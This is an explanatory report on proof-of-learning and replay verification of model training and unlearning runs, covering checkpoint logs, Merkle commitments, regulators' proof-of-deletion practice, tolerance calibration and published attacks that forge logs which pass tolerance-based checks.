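# Proof-of-learning and replay verification of training and unlearning runs

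## What a training transcript is and what a verifier wants from it

Proof-of-learning and replay verification are methods for checking how a developer produced a machine-learning model. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and a verifier, such as an auditor, a regulator or a client, reruns parts of it and compares the results with the record. The verifier needs the record because the finished model is a file of numbers from which an outsider can learn very little about how it was made. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) considers clients who pay an outside provider to adapt a language model. The provider could skip some of the work, shrink the batches, substitute a cheaper base model or invent the records, and the client would still receive a model that runs and a loss curve that looks right.

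The same records could serve as evidence of machine unlearning, the removal of data or knowledge from a trained model. Suppose a publisher demands that a developer remove several thousand of the publisher's documents from a language model whose training data included them. The developer later delivers a new version, states that the documents are gone, and offers the record of the unlearning run as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on what the record contains and on which of several questions the publisher wants answered.

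### From one training step to a transcript

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, its weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a minibatch, a small group of examples from the training data, and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts those examples. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the words that actually came next. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Last comes the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes. In the simplest version, minibatch stochastic gradient descent, each weight moves a little way against its average gradient. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic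 Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step in a form equivalent to this:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σᵢ ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ)

Here wₜ is the weights before step t, b is the number of examples in the minibatch, ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on example xᵢ, and η is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.50 and a learning rate of 0.1. Two documents with gradients of 0.4 and 0.2 average to 0.3, so the weight moves to 0.47. Two other documents with gradients of 0.5 and 0.1 would also have moved it to 0.47, which causes a problem discussed later.

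Many language models train with a more elaborate optimizer, AdamW, which keeps a memory of earlier gradients. Writing gₜ for the minibatch gradient at step t, AdamW stores two running averages for each weight, known as the first and second moments:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

The settings β₁ and β₂ are just below one. The weight then moves by roughly η · m̂ₜ/√v̂ₜ, where the hats mark a correction that depends on the step number. A developer who restarted from saved weights alone would lose both averages. With the averages at zero and the step count back at one, m̂/√v̂ is the gradient divided by its own size, so the first update would move every weight up or down by about η, however small its gradient. Training would continue and might still produce a good model, but the run would differ from the original.

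Xia and colleagues therefore treat a checkpoint, the saved state of a run at one step, as a point from which a machine can resume the run. Their checkpoint holds the weights being trained, both AdamW moments, the states of the random-number generator and the scheduler (which sets the learning rate during training), the step counters, and a data cursor that marks the position in the training data. If the random-number state is missing, a network that randomly switches off some units during training will switch off different ones after resuming. Without the cursor, the next minibatch will contain the wrong documents. Storing the moments at the same numerical precision as the weights makes a full checkpoint about three times as large as the weights alone.

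Each training step takes the complete state Sᵢ₋₁ and a minibatch xᵢ and produces a new state Sᵢ. A long run chains together hundreds of thousands or even millions of these steps. The training transcript is the record of that chain: the checkpoints, the order of the minibatches, the code, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and batch size) and the random seeds. A replay also needs the training data, or at least the part that the replayed steps used.

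Saving every state would take too much storage, so developers save a checkpoint every so many steps. The stretch between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. To check step 730 of a run with checkpoints every 100 steps, a verifier loads the checkpoint from step 700 and executes the next thirty steps in order. If the replayed state matches the recorded one, the record passes at that point. In proof-of-learning, the best-known scheme of this type, the match need not be exact. Thudi and colleagues explain that different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the verifier accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded weights. A pass then means that the recorded state is a plausible result of the step, since other states within that distance would also have passed.

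### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A transcript that only the developer holds until the audit is weak evidence, because the developer can edit it before then. Cryptographic hashing makes such edits detectable and takes little computation. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one character gives an unrelated one, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A developer who publishes a checkpoint's hash today therefore cannot pass off a different checkpoint as the original next year.

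Publishing a hash in this way is a simple form of commitment. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say that a commitment must be binding, so that the developer cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents. A bare hash hides poorly when the contents are easy to guess, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the two hashes. Xia and colleagues address this by adding a random 256-bit string, called a salt, to each record before hashing it.

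A Merkle tree helps because a run has far too many records and documents to publish a separate hash for each. Suppose the training data consists of four documents, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function.

- The developer hashes each document, which gives four leaves: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C) and d = H(D).
- It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair: p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d).
- It hashes those two results together to get the Merkle root, r = H(p, q), and publishes only r.

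To prove later that C was among the four, the developer hands over C, d and p. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and checks that the result equals r. The developer does not reveal A, B or D. The proof needs two extra hashes for four documents and twenty for a million, since each level of the tree halves the number of branches.

Proving that a document is missing takes more evidence. If the publisher's verifier receives the whole list of leaves, it can recompute the root and look for c. If c is absent, this exact file is not on the committed list, but a copy of C with one comma changed would have a different hash, so the search would miss it. The list might also be incomplete, since a developer can train on a document without hashing it.

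The same limit applies to records of steps. Xia and colleagues use hashes to link each step's record to the one before it, which fixes the order of the run, and have the provider commit to the full record before anyone chooses which steps to check. They state that a valid hash does not certify that the computation took place. A provider who invents a run can still produce valid hashes for it. The commitment prevents later changes to the record, but the verifier has to replay steps to check that the computation took place.

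### What "removed" can mean

The forget set is the set of documents that the publisher wants removed from the model. In exact unlearning, the developer discards the old model and trains again without them. If the developer divided the training in advance so that each document affected only one part, only the affected part has to be retrained. Either way, the documents play no role in producing the new weights. Full retraining is expensive because it repeats most of the original training for every request.

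Approximate unlearning alters the existing model with a short procedure meant to imitate retraining or suppress the knowledge. One method that Thudi and colleagues describe, amnesiac machine learning, logs how much each piece of training data changed the weights, and on request subtracts the changes that came from the forget set. This is quick, but it leaves in the model all the later updates, which the training program computed from weights that the publisher's documents had already shifted.

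Certified unlearning adds a theorem that bounds how well anyone could distinguish the resulting model from a retrained one. The bound depends on assumptions about the model and the procedure, so a developer who relies on it has to show that its run meets them.

Exact unlearning sets the standard for the other two, and that standard concerns what data the model was trained on. The publisher may also care whether the model can repeat passages from its documents. A model retrained without any of the documents can still do so if reviewers have quoted them at length and the reviews remain in the training set.

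### Three claims that a record might support

The developer's statement that the documents are gone contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others open.

The computation claim is that the developer carried out the recorded steps and that those steps produced the delivered model. Replay tests this claim directly. The verifier also has to compare the hash of the final checkpoint with the hash of the model in use, because otherwise the developer could submit a valid transcript for one model and sell access to another.

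The data claim is that only the listed data shaped the model. A matching replay gives this claim limited support, because the run may have started from weights that had already learned the publisher's documents. Every later step could then replay perfectly from a list that omits them. The verifier therefore needs the training history back to randomly initialized weights, or some other reason to trust the first checkpoint.

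A deeper difficulty, raised by Thudi and colleagues, is that different minibatches can produce nearly the same update, as the one-weight example showed. A developer might therefore take the transcript of the original run, replace each minibatch that contains a forbidden document with a harmless one that moves the weights almost identically, and present the old model as one that never saw the documents. Thudi and colleagues report finding such replacements for standard models and datasets, within a small error at each step. They conclude that a training trajectory cannot formally prove that a data point was absent, and that the only unlearning claim an auditor can check is that the developer ran a particular algorithm. How widely the argument applies depends on how much error the verifier allows, because a replacement has to come close on all of a real model's many weights at once.

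The removal claim is that the information is gone from the model. It can be false when the data claim is true, as with the passages quoted in reviews. The reverse can also happen, since a document the model saw once among billions may leave nothing that anyone could recover, even though the developer used it. Evidence about the removal claim comes mostly from questioning and attacking the model itself.

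None of the three covers spare copies of the old weights. A developer can retrain honestly, pass every check and keep the old weights on another disk, and no record of the new run would reveal that copy.

### What authorities accept as proof of deletion

In the European Union, a demand for removal usually rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. It protects people whose personal data an organisation holds, so the publisher in the example could not invoke it merely as owner of the documents, but a person described in them might. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a European Data Protection Board (EDPB) report on an inquiry by 32 authorities that drew answers from 764 organisations, lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression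 and the defence of legal claims. The report says little about proof. Its recommendations on back-ups tell organisations to verify that erasure has taken place and to be able to demonstrate it, and they count automatic logging of each deletion as good practice. That advice suits a customer database, where a deleted row is gone once the back-ups expire.

In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) accepted that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and be recoverable from them. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, needs evidence that the likelihood of anyone extracting a person's data, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The documents that an authority should look for include risk assessments, descriptions of the measures taken at each stage, and reports of who tested the model, how, and with what result. A replayable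 record of training is not on the list, though it might count among the measures that "verified the lack of personal data". The EDPB also cautions that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. If a developer has processed data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. The EDPB mostly asks for evidence about the claim that data was removed, and gives little guidance on how to check the computation.

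The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more often ordered companies to destroy the model outright. Its settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever, was apparently the first to require deletion of models as well as data, according to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021). The litigation consultancy DisputeSoft reported that the commission approved the final order in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the biometric data of Ever's users. Everalbum had ninety days to delete them and to confirm this in a written statement "sworn under penalty of perjury". The deletion clause requires no technical proof, but other clauses require the company to keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance and to produce records within ten days of a written request. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe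 a later settlement with Weight Watchers that extended the remedy to models built on children's data.

A sworn statement deters lying because whoever signs it can be prosecuted if a lie comes out, but it gives the commission no way to discover the lie. Deletion orders may also be losing favour. In March 2026 the FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", and Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, noted that the commission's settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required no deletion. OkCupid had given user photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Although the settlement required no deletion, Clarifai certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the data, some three million photos. It also told a congresswoman's office that it had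 deleted any models trained on them, but had not answered questions about how many models that included, or how long they had been in use, when Reuters published *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

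## How proof-of-learning logs are made and checked

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training log that consists almost entirely of things a verifier can recompute, whereas Clarifai's certificate contains none. The log was meant for ownership disputes and outsourced training, not for deletion. In an ownership dispute, two parties claim the same model, perhaps because one of them stole the weights, and a court has to decide who trained it. In outsourced training, a model's owner spreads the work over other people's machines and needs to know that they really computed the updates they sent back.

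Proof-of-learning borrows from proof-of-work, in which Bitcoin miners show that they have used computing power by presenting a number that is hard to find but easy to check. Training leaves comparable evidence. Small hardware and software effects push every run along a slightly different path, so whoever trained a model holds a sequence of intermediate weights that nobody else could guess. Jia and colleagues wanted checking that sequence to take no more work than training, and forging a log to take at least as much work as honest training, even for someone who already has the final weights. They also wanted to leave the training algorithm unchanged, so that the developer only has to save more data than usual.

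*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapts the protocol to check whether a large training run obeyed rules about its data and settings. This use is much closer to the publisher's problem, because the party that might be lying is the one that trained the model.

### What the developer records

The log has four parts, each in the order of the training steps:

- **W**, the weights, which the developer saves every k steps. The number k is the checkpoint interval.
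- **I**, the indices that identify which training examples went into each minibatch.
- **H**, signatures of those examples, which in practice can be hashes.
- **A**, auxiliary information such as the hyperparameters, the optimizer, the loss function and the model's architecture.

The training program logs the indices, signatures and settings at every step, which takes little space. Thudi and colleagues, who introduced the scheme to the unlearning literature, reduce each entry to three items: the weights, the minibatch and the update rule that turns them into the next weights.

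The log includes signatures because an index only gives a position in a dataset. With indices alone, a developer who kept the dataset private could submit a false log and later invent examples that make it replay. Signatures in the published log prevent this. The developer can then withhold the data until a verifier requests particular minibatches, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. The verifier checks that the data received match the signatures.

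When training ends, the developer encrypts the log with the verifier's public key, signs it with its own private key, and publishes the result with a timestamp or on a public ledger. Encryption keeps a thief from copying the log, and the timestamp shows who had it first. In a dispute about unlearning, the published log would commit the developer to its account of the run.

The weights dominate the storage. If the run makes E passes through the training data, or epochs, of S steps each, they take up

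(E · S / k) · |W|

where |W| is the size of one set of weights. Jia and colleagues halve this by saving each number in 16 bits instead of 32, which adds very little error. Their formula counts weights alone, though, so a run that has to save AdamW's moments as well needs about three times the space.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a recent descendant of the protocol whose checkpoints do include the optimizer's state. It saves space instead by deleting checkpoints during training. At the end of each epoch, the developer commits to that epoch's checkpoints with one Merkle root, learns which segments the verifier wants to replay, and deletes the rest. For a network of about 300,000 weights, this cut peak storage from 2.3 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. They acknowledge that a developer who sees the choices epoch by epoch knows when the verifier has used up its budget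 and can fake the rest of the run.

### Checking where the run began

The verifier decrypts the log and checks the starting weights before replaying anything. Developers normally draw these weights at random from a standard distribution, for example a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the size of the layer. The developer must name a distribution from a public list, and the verifier compares each layer's weights with it using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between the actual spread of values and the spread the distribution predicts, and converts it into a p-value, the probability that a genuine random draw would show a gap at least that large. The verifier rejects the log if any layer has a very low p-value.

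The test can detect training after only a few updates. When Jia and colleagues tried it on two image classifiers, at least one layer's p-value fell below 0.01 after an average of seven updates in ResNet-20 and a single update in ResNet-50. At that point, both networks classified images barely better than chance. A developer can therefore hardly pass off unaltered trained weights as a fresh start. The verifier must also allow for the number of layers. If it tests 50 independent layers at a cutoff of 0.01, about 40 percent of honest starts will fail in at least one layer. Dividing the cutoff by the number of layers, a standard correction that Jia and colleagues mention, avoids this problem.

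### Choosing and replaying segments

Replaying the whole log would cost as much as training, so the verifier checks a selection. Jia and colleagues select the segments in which the weights moved furthest, Q of them in each epoch:

1. The verifier measures the distance between every pair of consecutive checkpoints. This requires all the saved weights but no training.
2. In each epoch it ranks the segments by that distance and takes the Q largest.
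3. For each one it obtains the training examples and checks their signatures.
4. It loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment and runs the k recorded steps.
5. It measures the distance between its own result and the developer's next checkpoint, and rejects the log if that distance exceeds the tolerance δ.

Verifiers prefer to check large updates because this catches a particular forgery. A thief fine-tunes a stolen model for one epoch, which produces a genuine log that starts from the stolen weights. The thief also briefly trains a fresh network, which produces a genuine log with a random start, and then joins the two. Every step in the combined log replays correctly except at the join, where the weights jump from the fresh network's to the stolen model's. Jia and colleagues built such logs and found that the jump was far larger than any honest update, so checking only the largest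 update in each epoch would catch it. With checkpoints at every step and 390 steps per epoch, a verifier who instead checked one random step per epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

They also noticed that a forger who knows Q can defeat the rule by raising the learning rate to make Q genuine but very large updates in each epoch. The verifier will check those and miss everything else. Fang, Jia and colleagues later carried out this attack in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). The protocol in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore also checks randomly sampled segments. The rule also works poorly for runs that pass through their data only once. Such a run has a single epoch, so the verifier would replay only Q segments of the entire run unless it ranked shorter stretches separately.

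Checking costs E · Q · k training steps. The ResNet-20 experiment makes a convenient example, with 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The network has about 270,000 weights, which at four bytes each come to 1.08 megabytes. With Q = 1 the figures are:

| Checkpoint interval k | Checkpoints saved | Storage | Steps replayed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.3% |
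| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 7,800 | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 78,000 | 100% |

Longer intervals between checkpoints reduce the developer's storage but increase the verifier's computation in the same proportion. Jia and colleagues point out that developers commonly save a checkpoint once per epoch already, and that the errors at that interval stay well below the distance between unrelated models. But with one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch is a single segment, so the verifier can't select a subset of its segments to check and has to repeat the whole run.

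Replaying steps also reveals training data to the verifier. By Jia and colleagues' formula, the expected fraction of the dataset revealed is 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. In the middle row of the table, this is practically the whole dataset, because the verifier receives a tenth of the data in each of 200 epochs. Even replaying one step per epoch would reveal about 40 percent. For private data, Jia and colleagues suggest multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two parties compute on data that one of them keeps hidden, but it requires extra computation.

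Honest developers can also fail verification, because every selected segment has to pass. If each honest segment passed with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, a log with 200 selected segments would pass only 82 percent of the time. A verifier can avoid false accusations by setting a generous tolerance, but this also makes logs easier to forge.

### Setting the tolerance

Jia and colleagues model a training step as the ordinary update plus a small random term:

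wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) + zₜ

The term zₜ stands for noise from the hardware and low-level software. Under the assumption that this noise has the same distribution at every step and is independent between steps, the entropy of the run, a measure of how many different paths it might have taken, provably grows in proportion to the number of steps. A verifier who repeated the whole run from the original random weights would therefore drift away from the recorded path. Loading a recorded checkpoint at the start of each segment removes the drift accumulated up to then.

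*Proof-of-Learning* measures the drift by training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. The errors below are fractions of the paper's "reference distance", which is the distance between two models that share an architecture and dataset but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. All distances are straight-line (Euclidean) distances between sets of weights.

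| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Largest error when replaying single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Error after repeating the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The same, with deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Single steps could be replayed almost perfectly, but repeating all 78,000 steps of the ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights and minibatch order gave a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced the error for the smaller network but not for the larger one. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Fang and colleagues measured the reference distances again and got nearly the same values, 71.5 and 58.1, so these distances seem stable for the two networks.

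The tolerance δ must lie between the largest honest error and the reference distance. For ResNet-20 with single-step segments, that range is about 0.07 to 71. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, sets δ two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, or about 0.7 here. Another rule of thumb, from the original paper, sets δ to the average size of a few training updates. Longer segments accumulate more error and need a larger δ, and the right value also depends on the hardware, architecture, data and learning rate. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law might prescribe acceptable ranges.

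The lower limit is clearly justified, because a smaller δ would reject honest developers. The upper limit is much less convincing, because it guarantees only that an unrelated model will fail. A verifier wants to catch a developer who changed one segment, and that segment may end far closer to the honest result than an unrelated model would. Fang and colleagues also question the assumption that the noise is similar at every step. If it varies, a single δ large enough for the noisiest honest steps will be too loose for the others.

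Nguyen and colleagues use a relative measure instead. They divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the error is as large as that distance. The verifier trains its own model, replays segments of that run, and sets the tolerance δ to ten times the largest error it finds. For a small image network whose GPU operations do not repeat exactly, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. With a tolerance of 0.65, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 even though the last 15 of its 50 steps were never run.

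Calibration can also take longer than the replay. Measuring the reference distance requires training two complete models, unless the verifier accepts the developer's figure. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, on an Nvidia H100 processor, training the network took 25 seconds and replaying ten segments took 0.4 seconds. The whole verification took 52 seconds, mostly because the verifier did its own training run.

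### Why forging a log was supposed to be expensive

A thief with only the final weights might try to build a log backwards. Each step back means finding the earlier weights from which one ordinary update would have led to the later ones, that is, solving

wₜ₋₁ − wₜ − η∇L(wₜ₋₁) = 0

for wₜ₋₁. In the earlier example with a single weight, training moved it from 0.50 to 0.47. Someone who knows only the 0.47 cannot simply add the update back, because the update depends on the gradient at the starting weight, which is the unknown. The thief has to guess a starting weight, compute the gradient there, see where the update leads, and adjust the guess. Each guess costs about as much as a training step, so working backwards through the run costs at least as much as training did.

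Experiments supported this. On LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, inverting a step took at least ten times as many gradient computations as making one. Taking fewer, larger steps backwards did not help, because errors grew quickly once the learning rate exceeded 0.0001. When fifty inverted steps on the ResNets were replayed, the errors were 0.048 and 0.016 of the reference distance, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest steps, and the weights they reached failed the test for a random start. Jia and colleagues also considered training forwards with an extra loss term that pulls the weights towards the stolen ones. A verifier would reject this because the term contains the final weights, which an honest developer could not have known in advance.

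This case for security is empirical and heuristic. Jia and colleagues offer a conjecture about how much computation inversion takes, limit it to numerical root-finding, and write that they know of no way to prove it. A forger may not need to invert anything, because the log only has to pass the verifier's checks, and false checkpoints might pass them without lying on any path that training could have taken. In the 2022 paper, which all seven of the original authors co-wrote, Fang and colleagues accept that other researchers had already refuted the claim that forging takes as much computation as training, and they present forgeries of their own that take less. They attribute the lack of a proof to the open problem in learning theory of whether someone who knows a run's final weights can find a valid path to them with less computation than training.

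The argument would fall short for unlearning even if someone proved the conjecture. It concerns a thief who has the final weights, the data and the hyperparameters but lacks the random seeds, the order of the minibatches and the intermediate weights. A developer who wants to misreport its own run has all of these and can start from a genuine log. The argument also doesn't treat a forgery as a threat if it takes more computation than training. That makes sense for a thief who wants to avoid the computation of training, but a developer who wants to keep using the publisher's documents might accept the extra computation.

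### Unlearning starts from a trained model

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model's weights, which would fail the test for a random start. Jia and colleagues call this a warm start. The usual example is fine-tuning, where a developer continues training a model on a different dataset. They worried that a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and explain the stolen weights as a lucky initialization. To prevent this, they propose a chain of trust, in which the log of a warm-started run must come with a previously published log for the starting weights. If that earlier run also started from a trained model, that model needs a log too, and so on back to a random start.

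They do not discuss unlearning, but the requirement also applies there, because replaying only the unlearning run does not show what its starting weights had already learned. The original training data might have held a second copy of the publisher's documents under other file names, and an unlearning run aimed at the listed copies might have missed it. Only the log of the original run could show which examples the model learned from, and its reliability depends on how hard it is to forge.

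Most of the verifier's work is therefore checking the original run. With the settings in the middle row of the earlier table, checking a 390-step unlearning run would take 39 steps, while checking the original run would take 7,800. The verifier has to check the original only once, because it can keep a list of logs it has accepted and look the model up when the next removal request arrives. However, an honest developer becomes less likely to pass with each log added to the chain. If each of two logs passes 82 percent of the time, both pass 67 percent of the time, and Jia and colleagues expect very long chains to become impractical for this reason.

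A developer who saved no checkpoints during the original training cannot produce the log afterwards. Noise in training makes the intermediate weights impossible to guess, and it also prevents the developer from recovering them by rerunning the training, as the whole-run errors in the ResNet experiments show. The developer would have to train a new model and log that run instead. Leaving the publisher's documents out of the new run would be exact unlearning, and the log would start from random weights, so it would not depend on an earlier log.

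## False transcripts that pass tolerance-based checks

The log of an original training run helps the publisher only if the developer would have had trouble faking it. *Proof-of-Learning* calls a false log a spoof if it passes verification and takes less computation to make than honest training. Other researchers produced spoofs within the year. In most of their experiments, the attacker has stolen a model's final weights and needs a log that ends in them. Each spoof exploits either the assumption that every honest replay ends within a small distance of the record or the assumption that the segments the verifier checks are representative of those it skips.

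### Small steps inside the tolerance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reversed the usual order of training by choosing the checkpoints first and then looking for data that would appear to lead from each one to the next. They borrowed a technique for making adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for people to notice that cause a network to misclassify them.

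Their first attempt failed. They trained a fresh network for a while, then altered a final batch of images so that training on it would move the weights the rest of the way to those of the stolen model. On CIFAR-10, the replay error was 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.03 for an honest log, and the forgery took as long as training. Fang and colleagues could not make this attack work either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 changes 270,000 weights, so altering an image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. This argument is weaker for a batch of 128 images, which contains more numbers than the network has weights.

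In their second attempt, Zhang and colleagues placed neighbouring checkpoints closer together than the tolerance δ, so a replay that hardly moved the weights would still end within δ of the next checkpoint. The altered images only had to produce a gradient near zero. Ten rounds of alteration cut the gradient's squared size from about 61 to 0.12. The starting weights passed the statistical test because it checks the spread of values in a layer but not their positions. A forger can therefore draw genuinely random values and arrange them to lie as near the stolen weights as possible.

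By Zhang and colleagues' count, each forged step took 31 gradient computations, while an honest step takes one. The forger still saved work by listing far fewer steps. In a third version they altered all the batches of a segment together, which was faster. For each version, the table gives the range of log lengths that passed and took less time than honest training:

| Network and data | Steps in the honest run | Second version | Third version |
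|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Fang and colleagues found that these results depended on lenient settings. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used a checkpoint interval of k = 100 and a tolerance of δ = 0.1, which lets a replay of 100 steps end a tenth of the reference distance away from the record. When Fang and colleagues reduced both values tenfold, the attack stopped working. The gradient cannot reach zero because deep-learning software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, which keeps the loss above zero even for a perfectly classified image.

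The verifier sets k and δ, so Fang and colleagues conclude that it can easily block the attack. But reducing k from 100 to 10 multiplies the developer's storage by ten. The original paper described one checkpoint per epoch, or k = 390, as common practice, so a real verifier might have accepted a looser setting than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked.

### The reproducibility assumption

Fang and colleagues then looked for the underlying weakness. The first assumption they state is that there is a single bound δ such that any honest step, replayed with the same data and settings, ends within δ of the recorded weights.

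One attack exploits a loose constant tolerance δ without altering any images. The attacker writes a false log in which the weights move from a fresh initialization to the stolen weights in very small steps, and reports a learning rate so low that replaying a step barely changes the weights, whatever the data. The recorded and replayed changes are both far smaller than δ, so the difference between them is also below δ.

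Suppose the fresh start lies 71 units from the stolen weights, about the reference distance for ResNet-20, and the log has 2,000 checkpoints. Each recorded move then covers about 0.036 units (71 / 2,000). Fang and colleagues set δ to 0.008 of the reference distance, or about 0.57 units here, which is about sixteen times the length of a move. Lowering δ helps the verifier little, because the forger can take smaller steps while honest logs begin to fail.

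Fang and colleagues tested the attack on the same two networks as the original paper. The false logs passed even though the verifier was assumed to replay every segment. The forger does no training and is allowed at most one forward pass (one evaluation of the network on a batch) to make each checkpoint. An honest training step takes as much computation as about three forward passes, so a 39-step segment takes about 117. The forger therefore does less than one percent of the honest computation.

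### The representativeness assumption

The second assumption is that checking a small subset of updates is enough to validate the whole run. This holds if the subset is what Fang and colleagues call representative, meaning that it contains at least one invalid update whenever the run does.

Checking only the Q largest updates in each epoch does not reliably catch a forged transcript, because a forger can use the learning rate to decide which updates are largest. The original proof-of-learning paper noted this possible weakness, and Fang and colleagues tested it with Q = 5. Their forger made five genuine updates per epoch and invented the other checkpoints. The verifier selected the genuine updates every time, and would have had to check more than five per epoch to find an invalid one.

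Fang and colleagues estimate that the forger needs an average of 3kQ/s + 1 forward passes per recorded update, where s is the number of steps in an epoch. With a checkpoint at every step (k = 1), Q = 5 and s = 390, this gives 1.04 forward passes, about a third of the computation in an honest step. Most of that is the one forward pass allowed for inventing a checkpoint, which they describe as an upper limit. The forger trains for only 5 of every 390 steps.

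A verifier could hinder this attack by keeping Q secret until the developer has submitted the log. Keeping δ secret is less useful against the attack that uses a tiny learning rate, because the forger can make the moves smaller than any plausible δ.

### A tolerance that shrinks with the update

Fang and colleagues propose to replace the constant tolerance with one that depends on the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

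Here g is the recorded change in the weights over a segment, g′ is the change the verifier gets by replaying that segment, ‖·‖ means length, and α is a number the verifier chooses. The next table applies both rules to a model with two weights, using a constant tolerance of 0.7 and α = 0.1.

| | Honest segment | Forged segment |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded update g | (3, 4) | (0.03, 0.04) |
| Replayed update g′ | (3.1, 3.9) | (−0.0003, −0.0004) |
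| Distance between them | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Constant tolerance | 0.7: passes | 0.7: passes |
| Relative tolerance | 0.498: passes | 0.00005: fails |

The forged replay moves in the opposite direction from the record and only a hundredth as far. The check doesn't detect this because both moves are small relative to its constant tolerance.

The relative rule limits errors in both size and direction. The longer update can exceed the shorter by at most a fraction α. Two updates of equal length L that point φ degrees apart are separated by 2L · sin(φ/2), so they pass only if 2 · sin(φ/2) is less than α. With α = 0.1, the angle must stay below 5.7 degrees. The permitted angle is smaller if the lengths differ.

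Fang and colleagues tested the rule with α = 1, and the verifier rejected both their own tiny-step forgery and Zhang and colleagues' second version. To check that the rule would not also reject honest training with small updates, they trained a model honestly with a learning rate a hundred times lower than usual. The model passed in all five runs.

At α = 1, though, the rule accepts updates up to 60 degrees apart, and one may be twice as long as the other. The rule still excludes an unrelated update, because two random directions among hundreds of thousands of weights are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. But a developer who changed part of the data in a segment could produce an update at much less than 90 degrees from the honest one.

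Nguyen and colleagues' relative error has a similar effect, but their loosest tolerance, 0.84, allows an angle of up to 57 degrees. They tested one way of fabricating a run, in which the forger submits the same checkpoint as both the start and the end of each skipped segment. They did not test logs designed to pass replay.

### Why there is no proof of security

The repair defeats the attacks that Fang and colleagues knew of, but they do not claim that it is secure, and proving its security would require three things that nobody has.

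Fang and colleagues prove that for any share of honest steps a verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest tolerance that accepts them. For any share of forged steps it is willing to let through, there is also a largest tolerance that lets through no more than that. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance can meet both aims. To calculate either limit, the verifier would have to know how the noise in training is distributed at each step, and that distribution depends on the developer's hardware and software.

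A proof would also need a way to find a representative subset of updates. The verifier would have to know which updates were necessary for the run to reach its final weights, or which would have been different if an earlier one had been wrong. Researchers who study how neural networks learn have not settled how to identify these updates.

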